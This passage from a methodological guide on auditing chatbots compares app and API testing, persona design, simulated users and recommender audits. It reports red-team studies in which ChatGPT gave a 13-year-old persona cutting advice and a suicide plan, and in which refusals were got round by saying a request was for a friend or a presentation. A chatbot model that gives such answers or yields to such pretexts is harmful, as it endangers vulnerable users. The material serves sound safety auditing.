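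It would not cover injunctions. A company can also ask a court to forbid the auditor to use its product at all, which could end an audit without any award of damages. The public-policy argument would therefore matter most when a company seeks an injunction.

### The cost of being sued

Media Matters spent about $15 million on lawyers in 20 months, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Top Liberal Group Falls Into Crisis* (2025). The figure covers both the lawsuits by Elon Musk, X's owner, and FTC investigations, so the cost of the suits alone is unclear. CCDH won its case in less than eight months but was still waiting for the result of the appeal more than two and a half years later.

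The cost of defending a lawsuit depends partly on where the company sues. California's anti-SLAPP law lets a defendant who defeats such a suit early recover legal fees. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ended the right to appeal immediately when a judge denies an anti-SLAPP motion (MLRC, *Ninth Circuit Eliminates Interlocutory Review from the Denial of Anti-SLAPP Motions*, 2025), but it kept the fee rules. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) suggests the law may survive in the circuit's federal courts mainly as a way to recover fees. Texas has a similar law, but the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, held in 2019 that it does not apply in federal court.

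A lawsuit also gives the company access to the auditor's files through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents. X asked Media Matters for the name and address of every donor. O'Connor ordered the group to search for these records and list any it considered privileged. When it did not do so for two of the requests, he ordered it to hand over the records.

In *X Corp. v. Media Matters for America* (2024), the Fifth Circuit put that order on hold because the requests went beyond what the case needed. The judges noted Musk's statement that X would pursue "anyone funding that organization", but they also called the group's defiance "puzzling". In April 2026, according to *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists* (Brewer, 2026), O'Connor's court ordered Media Matters to give X its employee lists and information about its editorial process.

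Auditors should assume that a company's lawyers may read the test plan, the unused transcripts and the team's messages. A message like "keep going until it says something awful" would be hard to explain in court, even if the plan called for a fixed number of attempts. Deleting it once a lawsuit seems likely could lead to penalties. Before opening the first account, the team should decide who needs to know the names of donors and volunteers, and find out whether its university or insurer would pay for a legal defense.

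## Choosing between the product, the API and a copy

Before writing any personas, an auditor has to decide which system to test. The options are the consumer product (usually a website or phone app), the company's API, and a copy that the auditor builds by giving a model the product's instructions. Sometimes only one of these will work. For example, an auditor who wants to know whether a parental alert arrives has to use the product, because nobody can link a parent to an API request. An auditor could test a chatbot's advice on dieting through any of the three, but the results might differ a great deal.

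Most researchers use the API. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites a review of 113 studies of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. In 96% of those studies, the researchers relied mainly on APIs.

### How far the API is from the app

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, put the same test questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the app and the API. They turned off memory and, where they could, web search, and sent the two copies of each question within seconds of each other. On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API.

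Some gaps were much larger. In a test of sycophancy, the researchers described the same quarrel from each person's side in separate conversations. A model failed if it told both people they were right. Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28.4 points worse on this test in the app than through the API. Klem and Peters ran a similar test on four chatbots and also found more sycophancy in the apps overall, but DeepSeek sided with both people less often in the app (43% of quarrels) than through the API (82.3%).

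The gap between the API and the app can also change direction between versions of one product. In the 56 conversations of *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior, such as reinforcing delusions, through the API as in the app. With ChatGPT-5, the app did somewhat worse. The researchers used API versions that OpenAI's documentation recommends for studying ChatGPT's behavior. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), which scores how far chatbots endorse a pseudoscientific claim, also found gaps in both directions. GPT-4.1 scored 34.7 through the API and 12.6 on the web, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 15.0 through the API and 35.7 on the web. An auditor therefore cannot correct an API result by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

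Adding the app's instructions to an API request does not reliably solve the problem either. Wang and colleagues tried this for five of their systems, using system prompts that people had published online. The API's answers became about as inconsistent as the app's, but the average absolute gap in accuracy only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. The published prompts may have been incomplete or out of date. The companies may also have been running a slightly different model in the app, which outsiders cannot check.

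### Cost, scale and legal exposure

| | Consumer product | API | Auditor's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | What a customer with that kind of account gets | The model with few of the product's other layers | Depends on how many layers the auditor can rebuild |
| Cost | Mostly staff time, plus any subscriptions | A small fee per request | API fees, plus the work of building and checking the copy |
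| Scale | Usually hundreds or thousands of messages | Tens of thousands in a day | Same as the API |
| Repeatability | Poor, because the company can change the product at any time | Better if the company offers a fixed, dated version of the model | Good for the instructions; good for the model only if the auditor can keep using the same version |
| Legal exposure | Highest, because of false account details and bans on automation | Lower, but usage policies still apply | Like the API, but higher if the auditor extracts a secret system prompt |

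Auditors can send queries much faster through an API than through the product. *Computer says 'no'* (2023), a study of hiring bias, used a script to send ChatGPT's API 34,560 pairs of job openings and résumés in about eight hours. Wang and colleagues limited their automated browser to 150 questions every three hours, partly to avoid bot detection. At that pace, the hiring study would have taken about 29 days.

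An API test usually needs no invented person, so the auditor can register truthfully and avoid most of the legal problems with false identities. However, the company then knows whose account it is and could in principle treat it differently. Using an API also doesn't guarantee repeatable results. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* tested the same API version again two months later and found that its behavior had reversed.

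### The order of decisions

*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* puts the choice of system first. Only then do the auditors collect realistic prompts, rewrite them in the dialects they want to compare, send them and judge the answers. The framework was written for dialects, but its advice on choosing a system applies to most chatbot audits. An auditor who is considering a copy should ask four questions:

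1. Can the auditor afford to test the real product? If so, a copy is probably unnecessary.
2. Does the auditor know which model the product uses, and can they send requests to it?
3. Does the auditor know the system prompt?
4. Does the product have other safeguards or tools, and can the auditor reproduce them?

A "no" to the second or third question means the copy may be too different from the product to be worth testing. A "no" to the fourth only limits what the copy can show. For example, Khan Academy's tutoring chatbot, Khanmigo, uses a calculator for numerical problems, so an auditor whose copy lacks one should ignore the copy's arithmetic mistakes.

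The housing group that wants to test a landlord's leasing bot would probably use the product itself, since it needs only a few hundred short inquiries. A copy would be a poor substitute because the group would not have the landlord's private instructions. If the bot turns away voucher holders, those instructions may be the reason.

An auditor who builds a copy should also run a small manual audit of the real product and compare the answers. The dialect researchers did this with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. They typed 720 prompts into the Amazon app, then built a copy from a different model, GPT-4o-mini, and a system prompt that someone had posted online as Rufus's. The copy matched Rufus more than 90% of the time in whether it expressed uncertainty, for instance by asking the user for more details.

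That agreement may mean little, because two chatbots that each expressed uncertainty in a random 5% of their answers would agree about 90% of the time by chance. More reassuringly, the copy, like Rufus, gave worse answers to prompts in minority dialects. But it had no access to Amazon's catalog, so the researchers could not use it to test whether answers about products were correct. An audit of the copy alone would therefore have missed their clearest finding, which concerned questions that leave out the verb "to be", such as "This jacket machine washable?" This way of speaking is common in African American English. In 25 of 36 such cases, Rufus searched for other products instead of answering. With the verb included, it answered incorrectly in only 6 of 108 cases.

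### What "Fake Friend" measured

*Fake Friend*, an audit of ChatGPT that CCDH published in August 2025, used both the app and the API. Researchers invented three American 13-year-olds: Bridget, who was depressed; Sophie, who was fixated on losing weight; and Brad, who wanted to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs. Each had a list of 20 prompts and a free ChatGPT account with a 13-year-old's birth date. The researchers recorded conversations of up to two hours, in which they worked through the list and followed up on the chatbot's suggestions.

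Within two minutes of registration, ChatGPT told Bridget how to cut herself "safely", and within 65 minutes it wrote a suicide plan. When it refused a request, the researchers could usually get an answer by saying the information was for a friend or a presentation.

The researchers then sent each of the same 60 prompts to the API 20 times and read all 1,200 responses. They judged 638 of them (53%) harmful. Of these, 297 also offered a follow-up, such as a more personalized plan.

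The accounts support the claims that anyone could register as a 13-year-old without proof of age or a parent's consent, and that ChatGPT gave such accounts dangerous advice. These are serious failures even if they happened only once. But three partly improvised conversations cannot show how often they happen.

The 53% comes entirely from the API, so it is not a rate for teenagers using the app. The API requests did not come from the three teenagers' accounts, so OpenAI had no registered birth date to act on. They also bypassed any safeguards that existed only in the app. Repeating a prompt 20 times does not reproduce a long conversation, in which earlier messages can affect the next answer. CCDH also chose the prompts because they were about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, so even a perfect test in the app would show how ChatGPT answers those 60 prompts, not how often a typical teenager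 receives harmful advice.

The figure for the same prompts in the app could have been higher or lower. The results for ChatGPT-4o in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* are weak evidence that it was lower, because that study used different conversations and measured different behavior.

CCDH's wording makes the figure easy to misread. The report says that ChatGPT "generated harmful responses to 53% of prompts", but 53% is the share of responses that were harmful. Each of the 60 prompts got 20 responses, so at least 32 prompts, and possibly all 60, drew at least one harmful response. *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025), CCDH's summary for the public, mentions the API in its description of the method but not in its list of findings, where the 53% appears directly above the advice given to the three accounts. A parent could easily conclude that all 1,200 responses went to accounts registered to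 13-year-olds.

CCDH's late-2026 test was better in this respect, because its 41% came from teenagers' accounts. But the drop from 53% to 41% doesn't show that ChatGPT improved, because the two tests used different systems and different sets of prompts.

### McGill's audit of four chatbots

Researchers at McGill University tested the app and the API separately and reported a rate for each (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026). Their *Online Harms AI Audit* examined ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI using the categories of harm in Bill C-34, Canada's proposed Safe Social Media Act. They excluded child sexual abuse material for legal reasons and wrote ten goals for the other six categories, such as getting a chatbot to encourage an eating disorder.

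An open-source language model played the user. It began with a harmless topic and worked toward the goal over up to 20 messages, while another model scored the replies. The researchers ran each goal three times in English and three times in French on each system, which yielded 420 valid conversations. The figures below are the shares of conversations in which the chatbot fully produced the harmful content.

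| Chatbot | API | App |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Claude | 2% | 7% |
| Meta AI | No public API | 5% |

Steel and colleagues also give a combined figure of 35%, but it averages four apps and three APIs, so it doesn't describe any product that people use.

ChatGPT's app seems to add a lot of protection, but the lower rate could be due to either its safeguards or a change of model. The API tests used GPT-5.3-chat, while the app mostly ran the smaller GPT-5.3-mini and occasionally the more capable GPT-5.5. This uncertainty hardly matters to a parent who wants to know how the app behaves, but it does matter to a regulator considering whether to require such safeguards.

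Meta AI's low rate also needs careful interpretation, because a filter stopped 87% of its conversations, mostly at the harmless opening messages. The app was hard to misuse in this test, but its filter may also have blocked innocent questions about the same topics.

Google released a new Gemini model during the audit, so the researchers repeated the API tests. The overall success rate barely changed, from 58% to 62%, and reporting it alone would have hidden larger changes in two categories. Attempts to get self-harm content succeeded in 4 of 12 conversations, down from 10, and attempts to get bullying messages succeeded in all 6, up from 1.

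The whole audit cost about $42 in API fees, plus staff time and the use of a university computer to run the simulated user. The app results are better evidence about the consumer products than CCDH's 53%, but they too are weak evidence about ordinary teenagers because, as Steel and colleagues point out, their simulated user was determined to get harmful content and knew something about overcoming refusals.

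### Elections, languages and interfaces

Language can matter as much as the choice of system. In 2024 Stanusch and colleagues sent Microsoft's Copilot 100 election questions in each of ten languages, twice each. On the European Parliament election, Copilot's filter blocked 93% of the English prompts but only 23% of the Greek ones. On the US election, it blocked 96% in English and 20% in German. An auditor who tested only in English would have concluded that the filter blocked nearly all election questions.

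The researchers repeated part of the test three months later. Copilot treated the four languages they checked more equally, but only because it now blocked about 30% of the prompts in each, down from 90% in English.

Other studies found different patterns, so an auditor cannot assume that English always gets the strictest treatment. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues collected more than 700,000 replies from 15 models and found evasive answers in 14.3% of cases in German and 24.9% in Zulu. In McGill's tests through the API, the new Gemini model was much harder to misuse in French (47%) than in English (77%), although its predecessor showed almost no difference.

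The Copilot study compared websites and did not include APIs. Since Copilot's filter seems to have been a separate layer of the web product, an API test of the underlying model would probably have missed it. Election audits that use APIs have this limitation. Proof News' *The Multiple Faces of Claude AI* describes a tool that its reporters built to study how AI models answer voters' questions. The tool used APIs to test several responses at once, so it did not test what a voter would have seen in an app.

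*Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) compared apps with APIs using 100 sensitive statements, a fifth of them about political ideologies. The researchers had to enter the statements in the apps by hand because the websites blocked their automated browser. An automated judge classified 18% of answers from both the ChatGPT and Gemini apps as withheld or softened, compared with 13% from ChatGPT's API and 9% from Gemini's. These figures are tentative because the judge often disagreed with the human reviewers. The two tests also differed slightly, because the researchers gave the API an extra instruction as a system prompt but had to put it in the user's message in the apps.

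### Matching the claim to the system

These results suggest some rules for what an auditor can claim:

- To say what users get, test the product, with the kind of account those users have. A claim about 13-year-olds on ChatGPT needs accounts with a 13-year-old's birth date.
- Use the API for claims about a model, such as whether it can produce a certain kind of answer or what a developer who builds on it should expect. It is also a cheap way to try out prompts before using them in the app.
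- Name the system in the same sentence as the number. CCDH could have written that its researchers "judged 53% of 1,200 responses from OpenAI's API harmful". That is hardly longer, and it would have prevented most of the confusion.
- Give separate figures for the app and the API, even if a combined one makes a better headline.
- Use a copy only for the kinds of answers that the auditor has also checked in the real product. A copy of Rufus that matches on uncertainty may still be wrong about jackets.
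- Do not credit a filter or a system prompt with a difference between the app and the API without evidence that both were running the same model.
- State the languages, the country and the dates of the test, and do not extend the result to others. "Copilot blocks election questions" was nearly true in English when the researchers first tested it in 2024, but it was false in Greek at the same time and false in English three months later.

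## Designing personas and matched comparisons

After choosing the system, the auditor invents the people who will appear to be using it. If the audit compares two kinds of users, these personas should be alike in everything except the trait under study. Fair-housing groups developed this method long before chatbots existed. In a paired test, two people, for example one Black and one white, separately ask a landlord about the same apartment. The organizers assign them similar incomes and housing needs and train them to follow the same script. Each tester writes down what happened without consulting the other. If the landlord offers the white tester two apartments and the Black tester none, income cannot explain the difference.

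### HUD's 2012 housing study

Fair-housing groups have used paired tests to investigate complaints since the 1960s, according to *Paired Testing and the Housing Discrimination Studies* (2014), from the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). HUD adopted the method for research and has run a national study about once a decade since 1977. For the 2012 study, testers carried out 8,047 paired tests in 28 metropolitan areas. The researchers picked homes at random from recent advertisements. They matched each white tester with a Black, Hispanic or Asian tester by age and gender, and assigned both incomes high enough to qualify easily (Turner, Santos and colleagues, *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012*, 2013).

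Landlords and agents rarely refused to meet the minority testers. In many tests they told both partners about the same number of homes, and sometimes they told the minority tester about more. On average, though, every minority group except Hispanic buyers heard about fewer homes:

| Minority testers, compared with their white partners | Homes they heard about | Homes they saw |
|---|---|---|
| Black renters | 11.4% fewer | 4.2% fewer |
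| Hispanic renters | 12.5% fewer | 7.5% fewer |
| Asian renters | 9.8% fewer | 6.6% fewer |
| Black buyers | 17.0% fewer | 17.7% fewer |
| Asian buyers | 15.5% fewer | 18.8% fewer |
| Hispanic buyers | No significant difference | No significant difference |

A renter who hears about four apartments cannot know that someone else heard about five, so complaints alone would not have revealed most of these differences.

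The researchers also checked whether agents could have recognized the testers' race. One set of coders judged it from each tester's name and a recording of their voice, and another set also saw a photograph. Agents treated testers worse if the coders could readily identify them as members of a minority. A chatbot auditor needs a similar check, because a product that never detected a persona's trait will seem to treat everyone equally.

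Some differences were due to chance. In one test, an agent showed the white tester two apartments, then told a Hispanic tester two hours later that nothing was available. This was probably discrimination, but other renters could have taken both apartments in the meantime. Agents also sometimes favored the minority tester, and Turner and colleagues subtracted those cases when estimating how common discrimination was. A chatbot auditor can send both personas' messages within seconds of each other and vary which goes first.

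Turner and colleagues think the study probably understated discrimination, partly because every tester was clearly qualified. Earlier research had found more discrimination against borderline applicants. The tests also ended before anyone submitted an application because, as HUD notes, testers cannot legally put false information in one.

### Heckman's objection

In *Detecting Discrimination* (1998), the economist James Heckman doubted that matched pairs of testers were really alike. He examined studies in which Black and white testers applied for the same jobs. In Denver, one pair applied for 18 jobs, and only the white tester got the job in five cases. Another pair applied for 53 jobs, and only the Black tester got the job in ten cases. The reverse never happened in either pair. Chance and the choice of employers may explain part of this difference, but the individual testers probably mattered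 too.

The testers' training may also have affected the results. *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2012) notes that one research group told its testers about "the pervasive problem of discrimination in the United States". Testers who expected rejection may have behaved in ways that made it more likely.

Heckman's other objection applies even if the testers are perfectly matched. An employer has to guess about qualities that an application does not show. Suppose that these hidden qualities are equally good on average in two groups but vary more in one of them, and that the employer knows this. Let x be the quality of the application, c the standard for getting the job, and σ the spread of the hidden qualities. If those qualities follow a normal distribution, then

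P(job offer) = Φ((x − c) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Let σ be 1 for group A and 1.5 for group B. If the researchers send applications one unit below the standard, 16% of group A and 25% of group B get offers. If the applications are one unit above it, the figures are 84% and 75%. An employer who holds everyone to the same standard therefore seems to favor group B in one study and group A in the other. The same effect can also hide real discrimination.

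Neumark proposes sending applications of varying quality, which lets a statistical model estimate the difference in spread between the two groups and correct for it. This works only if some qualifications matter equally for both groups. Chatbot auditors can at least vary the strength of the case. For example, the housing group that suspects a leasing bot of turning away voucher holders could invent applicants with incomes just below, just above and far above the landlord's minimum. If the bot favored voucher holders at one income and applicants without vouchers at another, the average gap between paired applicants would be misleading.

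### What identical wording does not fix

When testers apply in writing, their manner can't affect the comparison. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published an experiment in which employers responded more often to invented applicants with white-sounding names than to otherwise identical ones with Black-sounding names. Someone auditing a chatbot can likewise send it two messages that differ in a single word.

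However, that word may signal more than one thing. *AgentFairBench* (2026) asked four language models what they inferred from a set of names. All four identified the intended race every time, but one also judged 93% of the Black-sounding names to be lower in social status, while another judged none of them to be. If a chatbot gives worse answers to "Lakisha" than to "Emily", it may be reacting to race, class or both.

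*Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a study of chatbot bias in Chile, shows one way to separate the effects of gender and class. To study gender alone, the researchers used names that Chileans do not associate with a particular class. They then used high-status and low-status names for both men and women, which gave four groups to compare.

The choice of signal can change the result. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different signals of the same group changed the models' answers in ways that only partly overlapped. Even the direction of the bias depended on the signal. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), which used only names, warns that its conclusions may not apply to dialect, explicit statements or photographs. An auditor making a claim about a group should therefore test more than one signal.

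Dialect is even harder to isolate. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* criticizes a widely used dataset that pairs tweets in African American English with paid workers' "translations" into standard English. The workers also made the tweets more formal and removed swear words, though they had been told to keep most of the swearing. A chatbot that responded less warmly to the originals might have been reacting to the swearing rather than the dialect.

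The researchers prefer text from people who speak the dialect. If that isn't available, they recommend software that converts text into the dialect using grammatical rules documented by linguists. They advise against asking a language model to imitate a dialect, because models tend to exaggerate it. They also caution that tests using converted text can show bias against writing in African American English, but cannot directly show bias against Black Americans.

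Spelling mistakes cause a similar problem in age tests. They can make a persona seem young, but adults with dyslexia and people writing in a second language also make them.

### Five steps for a chatbot

1. Choose one trait and write down what would count as different treatment.
2. Decide how the product will learn about the trait. The auditor can enter it at registration, state it in a message or suggest it through behavior, such as asking for help with middle-school homework. These signals may have different effects. When Fowler's testers told ChatGPT that they were 13, it mentioned their age in a reply but left them in the adult version. An auditor should test each signal separately before combining them.
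3. Write a neutral script, with messages that either persona might plausibly send. Decide in advance how the persona will answer questions from the chatbot. Then ask someone who does not know the purpose of the audit to describe the person who wrote the messages. If they notice anything besides the intended trait, revise the script.
4. Add a control persona that differs from one of the others only in a detail that should not matter. This shows how much the replies vary for unrelated reasons.
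5. Fix the stopping rule: how many messages to send, how many times to repeat the conversation, and what ends it early. An auditor who keeps questioning the chatbot as a teenager until something goes wrong, but stops after three messages as an adult, has given it more chances to fail the teenager.

If the product's behavior depends on weeks of earlier use, the personas also need matching histories.

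Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot is more likely to suggest getting help with an oven when the user is a teenager than when the user is an adult. The chatbot works without a login, so the only sign of the user's age is in the opening message.

| | Teenager | Adult | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening message | "I'm 14. How do I bake a loaf of bread?" | "I'm 34. How do I bake a loaf of bread?" | "I'm 36. How do I bake a loaf of bread?" |
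| Next message | "How can I tell when it's done?" | Same | Same |
| Last message | "How do I get it out of the pan?" | Same | Same |
| Answer to any question from the chatbot | "I'm not sure. What do you suggest?" | Same | Same |
| End | After the reply to the last message, or earlier if the chatbot ends the chat | Same | Same |

The auditor runs each script 30 times in random order, each time in a new private browser window, and counts the conversations in which the chatbot advises getting help with the oven. If that happens 18 times for the teenager, twice for the adult and three times for the control, the stated age almost certainly matters. If the control's total is 15 instead, something else is affecting the replies.

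Adding "my mom said I could use the oven" to make the teenager sound more realistic would be a mistake, because the chatbot might react to the permission. To test the registered age instead, the auditor would delete the first sentence of each opening message and use accounts with different birth dates.

### Scripts, human testers and simulated users

A fixed script is easy to repeat and allows the closest match. It works well for short conversations like the one about bread, but a prepared message may make no sense after an unexpected reply.

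A human tester can respond naturally and follow up on something surprising, as CCDH's researchers did for *Fake Friend*. But testers may push harder when they expect the chatbot to fail, and testers' expectations were also a problem in the job studies. Unlike the researchers in those studies, chatbot auditors can address this by having one person open the accounts and another type the messages without knowing each account's birth date, as long as nothing on the screen reveals it.

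A language model can also play the persona. It can respond to what the chatbot says and hold thousands of conversations, and the auditor can give it the same instructions for every account. However, simulated users do not behave much like real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 451 people and 31 simulators the same 165 customer-service tasks. The researchers scored similarity to human users from 0 to 100, based on behavior, task success and ratings of the service. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

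The simulators were too polite and gave too much information at once. For example, 49% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's messages, and only 1% were short, compared with 29%. This made the AI agent's job easier. It completed up to 77.8% of the tasks with simulators, compared with 63.6% with people. Newer models may do better, but in this study the more capable models were not reliably more realistic. Telling one model how real customers behave improved some of its habits but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

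Simulators can also hide unequal treatment. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that an AI agent completed 50.6% of its tasks with speakers of standard American English but only 39.4% with speakers of African American English. The success rates with simulated users were off by an average of 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate by up to 9 points.

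Both studies concerned customer service, so they do not show which way the error would go in a teen-safety audit. A simulator that clearly explains its age and problem at the start may make a safeguard more likely to work. One told to pursue a harmful answer, like McGill's, may be much more persistent than most teenagers. A childlike style may also be hard to produce. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes interviews in which teachers who had tutored simulated students found the students' language too complex and their emotional responses lacking. It also reports that researchers seldom test whether a simulated person stays in character in long conversations.

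There is better evidence for using simulators to compare products. *MirrorBench* (2026) cites a study in which simulators with detailed user profiles ranked AI assistants much as people did, though only for math tutoring and writing documents. An auditor might therefore trust a simulator more readily to show that one chatbot is safer than another than to show how often either fails.

*SAFE-Teen* (2026), an evaluation of chatbots' responses to teenagers' mental health problems, uses a simulator but keeps some of the control of a script. A language model writes the teenager's messages in a casual texting style for up to 20 exchanges. If the chatbot offers help, the researchers compare what happens when the teenager accepts and when the teenager declines. Clinicians helped check the messages for realism without knowing which candidate simulator had written them.

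Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller, varied set of tasks. An auditor could do the same and report whether the main conclusions hold in the human conversations.

### An audit of age checks

*Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues, 2026) used fixed scripts to test whether ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity noticed that a user was under 13 and acted on it. All five companies' policies excluded children under 13, except that Google allowed them to use Gemini through accounts supervised by a parent.

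The researchers invented children aged 5, 7, 9 and 11. Some messages stated the child's age, birthday or school grade. Others only hinted at it through simple arithmetic, video games or television shows. The spelling matched the age, so the five-year-old wrote "i lik pepa pig". For contrast, they also wrote messages from a teenager asking about college applications and an adult asking about salary negotiations.

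After each message, the researchers asked the chatbot to guess the user's age. Some conversations contained one clue, while others contained all the clues for that age. Every conversation ended with a request for a short poem about dogs, which showed whether the chatbot would still respond. The researchers repeated each test three times, for a total of 1,050 experiments and 4,890 exchanges.

When a child stated their age or grade, the chatbots guessed that the user was under 13 in 93% of the short conversations and 99% of the long ones. They did so only 19% of the time after a single hint and 42% of the time after the last of six. No chatbot blocked the user in any of the 720 experiments with a child. In two of those experiments, a chatbot suggested involving a trusted adult, but neither asked for a parent's consent.

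The finding that no chatbot blocked a child persona is strong, because many of those personas stated their age outright. But it applies only to people who use the chatbots without logging in. The researchers would have needed 1,050 accounts to keep the experiments separate, so they used none. The audit therefore does not show what the companies do when an account has a child's birth date or a long history of childish messages. It also cannot show which hints mattered most, because the personas' spelling and interests varied with their ages.

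Figueira and colleagues suspect the chatbots of "willful ignorance", partly because they were less likely to guess an age when the hints pointed to a child. The evidence for this is weaker. For example, ChatGPT correctly worked out that a user born in July 2020 was five, then changed its answer to 16 "because it's 2026", which looks more like an arithmetic mistake than evasion. A chatbot's ability to guess a user's age when asked also does not show that the company had recorded that age.

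The researchers showed that such a check is feasible. They gave a Gemini model written instructions to end conversations with children, and it ended the conversation in 59 of 60 short tests in which the child stated an age or grade.

### Do leading prompts manufacture the result?

A company can object that the auditor wrote the prompts to get a bad answer. This objection is valid if the auditor claims to show how often teenagers receive dangerous diet plans from a chatbot, because the choice of prompts largely determines that figure. It doesn't apply if the auditor claims only that the chatbot will give a 13-year-old such a plan on request, because the auditor has to request one to test that claim.

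Auditors often reply that some users do ask such things. This reply is more convincing if the prompts come from real users. The audit of Rufus used questions that Amazon had suggested to customers or had reported customers asking, so Amazon could hardly call the questions leading. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* mentions that Khan Academy has released real students' conversations with its tutoring chatbot.

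Auditors have less material on which to base conversations about self-harm. Figueira and colleagues knew of no collection of children's chats with general-purpose chatbots, and thought it would be unethical to create one using products that exclude children. They cite lawsuits over harm to young people's mental health, which suggest that some young people have dangerous conversations but don't show how many. Without real messages, an auditor can ask clinicians who treat teenagers whether the prompts are realistic.

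It also helps to write each request in several versions, from a neutral question to a persistent attempt to get around a refusal, and to report the results for each version separately. CCDH's late-2026 test, for example, gave one rate for the original prompts and a higher one that included retries with workarounds. The first rate is much less open to the objection that the testers forced the result.

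A leading question can strengthen a finding if it pushes the chatbot toward the right behavior. Figueira and colleagues added "Give me a number" to their question about age because some chatbots tended not to answer. This probably made the chatbots seem more likely to estimate ages than they would be in ordinary use. But it also repeatedly brought up the user's age, which makes the finding that they blocked none of the children more convincing.

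## Building account histories: evidence from recommender audits

An audit that uses only new accounts can only show how a product treats new users. If the product also responds to a user's past activity, the auditor has to build a history for each persona. Auditors of social media have worked on this problem for years, because YouTube, TikTok and X base their recommendations largely on what a user has watched, liked and followed. Their audits show how to build these histories and how easy it is to misread their effects.

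### The basic procedure

Most of these audits follow four steps:

1. Create the accounts. Some auditors register each one. Others don't log in and let the site recognize the browser by its cookies, which is cheaper but can produce different recommendations.
2. Train them. Each account watches, likes or follows chosen content until the platform has had a chance to learn its supposed interests.
3. Measure what the platform recommends next.
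4. Compare the results with those of a control account that did everything the same except for the behavior under study.

Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) show in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* why auditors need control accounts. They expected TikTok to offer less popular videos as it learned a user's tastes. On accounts that liked videos by chosen creators or on chosen topics, the average number of plays per video fell by 64% between the first 125 videos and the last 125. But the average fell by 66% on control accounts that liked nothing, so the drop can't be attributed to the likes.

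### What YouTube recommended to partisan accounts

For *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues trained 100,000 sock puppets, none logged in. Each puppet watched 100 videos, for 30 seconds apiece, all from one of five political categories ranging from very left to very right. The researchers placed each video on this scale by checking which well-known partisans its audience followed on Twitter. They then recorded each puppet's YouTube homepage and had it play the "up next" video 20 times in a row.

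On the YouTube homepage, 58% of very-left puppets and 65.5% of very-right ones got a first video that matched the political leaning they were trained on, though 6.6% of very-left puppets got a very-right video first. As the very-right puppets followed the recommendations, their share of very-right videos rose by 37%, while the very-left puppets had no comparable increase.

The recommended videos hardly became more extreme. On a scale from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), the average for videos recommended to very-right puppets rose from 0.77 to 0.79. An earlier version of the paper, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), called the recommendations "increasingly radical", but the published version found no meaningful increase.

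The researchers also counted recommendations from channels that earlier studies had listed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic. These never exceeded 2.5% of recommendations, yet 36.1% of puppets encountered at least one. The two figures are compatible, because if every video had a 2% chance of coming from such a channel, about a third of puppets would encounter one within 20 videos. So the 36.1% figure is weak evidence that YouTube steers people toward these channels. The puppets also accepted every recommendation, unlike real viewers.

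### Counterfactual bots

An audit like this cannot show what a partisan viewer would have watched without following the recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to separate the recommender's effect from the viewer's own choices. They selected 125 real viewing sequences, each of 120 YouTube videos, from the browsing records of a panel of nearly 88,000 Americans. They deliberately included many people who watched far-right videos.

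For each sequence, four logged-in bots watched the first 60 videos in the same order, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three stopped imitating the person and followed simple rules: play the top "up next" video, a random video from the sidebar, or a random one from the homepage. The researchers calculated

preference = Y(person) − Y(recommender)

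where Y is the average partisanship of the videos watched in the second half. A positive result means that the person's own viewing was more partisan than the recommendations.

The estimated baseline gap was positive for all three rules, ranging from 0.016 to 0.047 on a scale where the standard deviation across videos was 0.08. The gap was small for people who watched mostly centrist news and grew with the far-right content in their history. On average, following the recommender led to less partisan viewing than the person's actual choices. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes a similar result from Twitter, where sock puppets that ignored the platform's suggestions of whom to follow built more homogeneous networks than sock puppets that accepted them.

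However, the real viewers had chosen videos with YouTube's recommendations on the screen. Their histories therefore include some of the recommender's past influence, and the experiment does not show what they would have watched without recommendations. The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

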